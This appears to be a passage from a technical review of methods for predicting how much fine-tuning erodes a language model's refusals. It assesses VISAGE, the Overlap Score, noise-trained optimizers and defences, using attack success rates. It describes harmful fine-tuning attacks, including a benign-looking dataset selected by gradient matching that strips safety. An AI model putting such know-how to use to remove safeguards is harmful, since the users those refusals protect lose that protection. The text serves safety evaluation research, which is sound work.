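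Comparing two models provides very little evidence, because a score with no connection to fine-tuning damage would rank them correctly half the time. The results at the three dataset sizes are not independent, because they involve the same two models and the same kind of data. A perfect ranking would arise by chance one time in 24 with four models and one time in 720 with six. Peng and colleagues had already computed VISAGE for six models, so testing all six would have required only more fine-tuning runs.

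The measured outcome also leaves little room for models to differ. After fine-tuning on ten examples, the supposedly safer model failed to refuse 443 of 520 requests and the other failed to refuse 464, a difference too small to matter to a developer choosing between them. Counting the gradient steps each model takes to reach an ASR of 50% would probably separate them better than comparing their ASRs near 100%.

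### Testing more models

Much of the work for a larger test is already done. *TamperBench*, the benchmark mentioned at the start, covers 21 open-weight models with 360 tampering trials each. Computing VISAGE for all 21 would take about 100,000 short answers and no new training. A rank correlation could then measure how well the ranking by VISAGE matches the ranking by damage. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. With two models it can only be 1 or −1, but with 21, a value above roughly 0.4 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Repeating the calculation with the starting ASR would show whether VISAGE predicts damage better by enough to justify the extra answers.

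Tests of this size are feasible. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) measured how much perturbation 72 small pretrained language models could tolerate before their loss on unseen text rose by a fixed amount. This tolerance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the margin-to-spread ratio, which is computed over the tokens that a model predicts correctly. Forecasting safety also requires knowing how tolerance to noise relates to lost refusals, which this correlation doesn't show.

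*LoX* (2025) compares models that received different amounts of safety training. After fine-tuning, the model with the fewest safety examples (22,500) had an ASR of 33%, and the one with the most (65,600) had 15%. This suggests that developers who know how much safety data went into a model could use that amount as a predictor, without a probe. The paper also proposes a ratio that compares how prominent safety information is in the weights before and after fine-tuning. The ratio correlates with the rise in ASR after training on school mathematics problems, but it can be computed only after fine-tuning.

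VISAGE itself has found a use that doesn't depend on prediction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses it to track how much safety a model loses as training goes on. The drift at step t is

VISAGE(θ₀) − VISAGE(θₜ)

and each score averages over 100 random directions instead of three. The range of α is set separately for each model. That suits a comparison between a model and its own earlier version, but scores measured over different ranges can't rank different models.

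### One model, seven datasets

To predict how much damage fine-tuning will do, a developer also needs to know which data the model will be trained on. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

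| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| SamSum (summaries of chats) | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
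| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Pure Bad (openly harmful) | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

Alpaca Top 100 contains the Alpaca examples whose gradients best match the gradient of harmful training. They read like ordinary instructions and answers.

Under full fine-tuning, the Llama model's harmfulness ranges from 1.38 after mathematics problems to 4.51 after openly harmful data. Its VISAGE score is the same whatever the data, so the score can't explain any of that range. Peng and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the tester doesn't have to guess what data people will use. But if harmfulness depends more on the data than on the model, a score that ignores the data can't predict most of the variation.

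In a standard variance decomposition, the choice of dataset explains about 77% of the variance in the 14 full fine-tuning scores and the choice of model about 6%. The rest comes from particular combinations of the two and from chance. A score with one value per model could therefore explain at most about 6% of the variance. These percentages apply only to this experiment, which used just two models and datasets deliberately chosen to range from harmless to openly harmful.

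A single score per model cannot rank models correctly for every fine-tuning dataset, because the order of the models changes with the data. After full fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the Llama model is much safer than the Qwen model (1.38 against 3.42). The two are nearly equal after Alpaca Top 100, and the Llama model is less safe after openly harmful data (4.51 against 3.98). The order also changes with LoRA, where the Llama model does worse than the Qwen model after risky financial advice but much better after bad medical advice.

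Springer and colleagues say that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but their table has two small exceptions, both for the Llama model with LoRA. It scored 1.10 after fine-tuning on SamSum and 1.10 after fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with 1.11 originally. Fine-tuning on benign data commonly causes damage, but not always.

### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues propose a score that does take the dataset into account. It measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights along the sharp directions for refusals. For each weight matrix, the calculation has four steps:

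1. Subtract the original matrix from the fine-tuned one to get the change, ΔW, and write its entries as one long list, vec(ΔW).
2. Multiply that list by a fixed random matrix P, which compresses it to 4,096 numbers.
3. Estimate the Fisher matrix F, the table of curvatures, in the same compressed space, using the original model and 100 safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset.
4. Combine them as OS = (P vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (P vec(ΔW)).

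This is the quadratic formula for the loss of refusals, applied to one matrix at a time, apart from the compression and a factor of one half.

Under full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets as intended. The bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored about as high as the openly harmful data, and the benign datasets scored much lower. This supports the idea that damage depends on an update's direction relative to the sharp directions.

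The one exception among the seven cases was Alpaca Top 100, whose Overlap Score was not clearly different from those of the benign datasets. Yet it raised the Llama model's harmfulness to 3.70, against 1.76 for 100 random Alpaca examples. This failure is especially important because the dataset looks innocent. A developer could spot a dataset of bad medical advice by reading it, but is more likely to need a warning about one like Alpaca Top 100. The gradient matching used to select its examples had, in effect, already singled them out as risky before any fine-tuning.

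Springer and colleagues suggest that the compression may have added too much noise, or that Alpaca may be too varied. The first explanation is plausible because, after compression to 4,096 numbers, two perpendicular directions typically appear to have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the true cosine between unrelated directions is typically about 0.00024, 64 times smaller. The score depends on the square of the overlap, so an update unrelated to refusals would score about 4,096 times too high. This noise could hide a small but real overlap.

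The floor also grows with the square of the update's length, so the score could be succeeding partly because the harmful datasets moved the weights further, regardless of direction. Comparing the Overlap Score with the squared length ‖ΔW‖² alone would show how much the curvatures improve the prediction.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness, even though the Llama model's LoRA results varied from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, which makes the original model's curvatures a poor guide, and that a formula based on those curvatures may miss how the path bends during training. The lack of a clear relation limits the score's use, because many people choose LoRA to save computing power.

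### Prediction before or after training

The formula for the Overlap Score contains ΔW, the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. Springer and colleagues say that the score requires only the fine-tuning dataset and the precomputed Fisher matrix, and that it can assess risk in advance, but in their experiment the prediction comes after training and before the safety test. By then, a developer can measure the damage directly by sending 80 harmful requests to the fine-tuned model.

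Predicting damage before fine-tuning would require replacing ΔW with something available earlier. The obvious candidate is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights, which takes one pass through the data to compute, but a score based on it could miss benign datasets that do damage. According to the theory in the same paper, the first gradient of a benign dataset may have almost no overlap with the sharp directions, and the harm comes from later bending. The paper also proposes a way to estimate the bending before training, but according to the paper it still takes too much computation.

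A checkpoint from early in training might be a reasonable compromise. If the Overlap Score after 5% of the steps predicted how harmful the model would be at the end, a developer could stop a dangerous run before using much compute. To be useful, the score would have to predict this better than testing the same checkpoint with harmful requests does.

Another approach is to score the training examples rather than the model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) aims to measure how much each example contributes to the loss of safety. It notes that tools for detecting toxic text can screen out openly harmful examples but can miss those that look harmless. Developers can also use the scores to decide which examples to remove.

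### Widening the basin on purpose

Comparing existing models doesn't show whether resistance to noise protects a model or is only correlated with something else that does. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by training models to resist noise, then checking whether fine-tuning did less damage. Their method, the Gaussian-augmented optimizer (GO), adds fresh noise to the weights at every training step, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses it to update the original ones. The model therefore learns to predict text well across a range of nearby weights.

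They used it to pretrain a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights on web text for 300,000 steps, with noise of σ = 0.01. They trained a second model without noise, using AdamW, a standard optimizer. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca with AdamW and measured how much of the original ability was left.

| | AdamW, before → after | GO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text (lower is better) | 2.94 → 3.49 | 2.97 → 3.37 |
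| LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | 38.3 → 94.1 | 40.8 → 80.1 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 32.4% → 26.8% | 32.9% → 28.3% |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 40.2% → 39.8% | 38.0% → 37.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 18.2% → 23.6% | 18.9% → 21.8% |

(LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.)

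The loss on web text rose by 0.40 in the GO model and by 0.55 in the other, so noise training prevented about a quarter of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that both models learned the new task, Alpaca, at nearly the same rate. Neither model forgot much on HellaSwag, and both improved on ARC-Challenge, so there was little damage for a wider basin to prevent.

The experiment shows that a model can be made to forget less of its pretraining, but none of its measurements concerns safety. The models had gone through no safety training, so they had no refusals to lose. Testing whether the same method would preserve refusals would require applying GO during safety training and then counting refusals after fine-tuning.

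### Checking the "strict correspondence"

Chen and colleagues claim a "strict correspondence" between resistance to noise and resistance to fine-tuning. To support this, they trained six models for 40,000 steps each: one with AdamW, one with GO, two with versions of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), and two with versions of continuous dropout. SAM computes each gradient after a short move in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and continuous dropout adds random noise to the activations. They then fine-tuned each model on several datasets and recorded its loss on the original web text at a series of distances.

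The table below, calculated from published values, shows how much that loss rose when noise moved the weights by about 169 and when fine-tuning moved them by about 1.7. C4 is a large collection of web text. The rows go from the most noise-resistant model to the least.

| Training method | Noise, σ = 0.015 | Fine-tuning on C4 | On mathematics | On code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous dropout, 0.4 | 0.03 | 2.49 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
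| GO | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Continuous dropout, 0.1 | 0.09 | 5.02 | 3.62 | 5.65 |
| SAM, 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| SAM, 0.1 | 0.17 | 3.59 | 2.63 | 3.01 |
| AdamW | 0.24 | 3.21 | 2.09 | 3.19 |

The correspondence is not strict, since the numbers do not consistently increase from top to bottom in every column. The model trained with dropout at 0.1 withstood noise better than the AdamW model but forgot the most on all three datasets. The model trained with dropout at 0.4 withstood noise best but forgot several times as much as GO. SAM at 1.0 ranked fourth in resistance to noise, but it forgot the least on C4 and code and tied with GO on mathematics.

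The rank correlation between the noise column and each fine-tuning column is about 0.3, rising to between 0.5 and 0.6 at the largest distances tested. With only six models, it would have to exceed about 0.8 to be convincing. At the largest distances, GO does best both under noise and on all three datasets. The data support the narrower conclusion that GO reduces forgetting, but they don't establish how well resistance to noise predicts forgetting in general.

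SAM trains against a harmful direction instead of a random one, so it may flatten some of the sharp directions that fine-tuning follows. This would explain why it can resist fine-tuning about as well as GO at this distance while resisting noise less well. SAM's strength setting also matters, since the weaker version did worse than AdamW on C4 and mathematics.

GO also improved resistance to noise far more than resistance to fine-tuning. At the highest noise level, σ = 0.035, the loss rose by 4.36 in the AdamW model and by 0.41 in the GO model, about 90% less. At the largest fine-tuning distance on code, it rose by 5.02 in the AdamW model and by 2.07 in the GO model, about 60% less. Even in GO's wider basin, the distance the weights move is a misleading measure of damage. Noise of length 394 raised the GO model's loss to 3.52, while fine-tuning on code raised it to 3.71 after moving the weights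 a distance of 2.3.

### Overtrained models

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* is a 2025 paper by Jacob Springer and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the Overlap Score. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper suggests that models with too much pretraining become harder to fine-tune because they are less robust to Gaussian noise in their weights.

This supports the general idea behind the probe, since sensitivity to noise and trouble with fine-tuning appear together. But it conflicts with another finding by Chen and colleagues. The basin of their small GPT-2 model widened throughout pretraining, and they suggested that longer training might protect a model against later damage. They call the two studies complementary and don't discuss the conflict. The basin could widen at first and narrow after much longer training, or the two groups may have measured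 noise damage differently. Adding noise to checkpoints from one very long pretraining run, and separately fine-tuning the same checkpoints, would show which explanation is right.

The overtraining finding also concerns how well models perform after fine-tuning, not whether they refuse harmful requests. Safety training comes after pretraining and could change the relationship.

### Fine-tuning a copy to find out

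The alternative to all these scores is to fine-tune a copy of the model and test it. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) is a toolkit for doing this systematically. It includes seven fine-tuning datasets covering text classification, reasoning, dialogue summaries, code and general instructions, and it measures ASR and general ability after fine-tuning. Its ASR relies on refusal keywords, so it can count gibberish as a successful attack, as a landscape test can, although a lightly fine-tuned model is much less likely to produce gibberish.

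A trial can take as few as five gradient steps, as in the ten-example attack, and testing the result requires far fewer answers than VISAGE does. Memory is the bigger obstacle, since Peng and colleagues used four graphics processors for full fine-tuning, while their probe can run on one. Trials with LoRA need much less memory, but they can be badly misleading about full fine-tuning. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on Alpaca Top 100, its harmfulness score was 1.18 with LoRA and 3.70 with full fine-tuning.

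Single trials can also mislead. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two defences against harmful fine-tuning, RepNoise and BECON, with three random seeds each. The harmful scores after 20 passes through the attacker's data were as follows (lower is better):

| Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
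| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |

RepNoise scores far better than BECON with the first seed but worse with the other two. Its scores have a standard deviation of nearly 15 points, so estimating its mean to within a standard error of 3 would take about 25 runs. BECON's scores vary by less than 2 points, so one run would be enough. A tester can't know whether one run is enough without repeating the trial at least a few times.

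The rest of the fine-tuning setup also matters. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) warns that small changes to an attack can change whether a defence appears to work. A model that keeps its refusals in one trial may still lose them with another learning rate or dataset. This makes VISAGE harder to validate, because the damage that the score has to predict is itself uncertain.

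For a company that knows its training data, a few full fine-tuning trials on that data are better than a probe because they measure the damage directly. The case for a probe is stronger when someone publishes weights for unknown users, but trials on several varied datasets still provide more direct evidence than a score that has been shown to predict damage in only two models. A high VISAGE score isn't a good reason to skip these trials, though a low one might justify running more.

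A noise probe makes more sense when the noise resembles the change the model will undergo, as with quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and so introduces many small rounding errors. Probes can also help locate weak points within a single model. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) adds noise to one layer at a time, records how much the model's safety falls, and combines this with a similar test for quantization to choose which layers to strengthen. This only requires comparing layers, so the scores don't need to predict what fine-tuning will do.

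Access can also determine which test is possible. Customers can fine-tune some closed models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, without seeing the weights, so they can run fine-tuning trials but can't probe the model by perturbing its weights.
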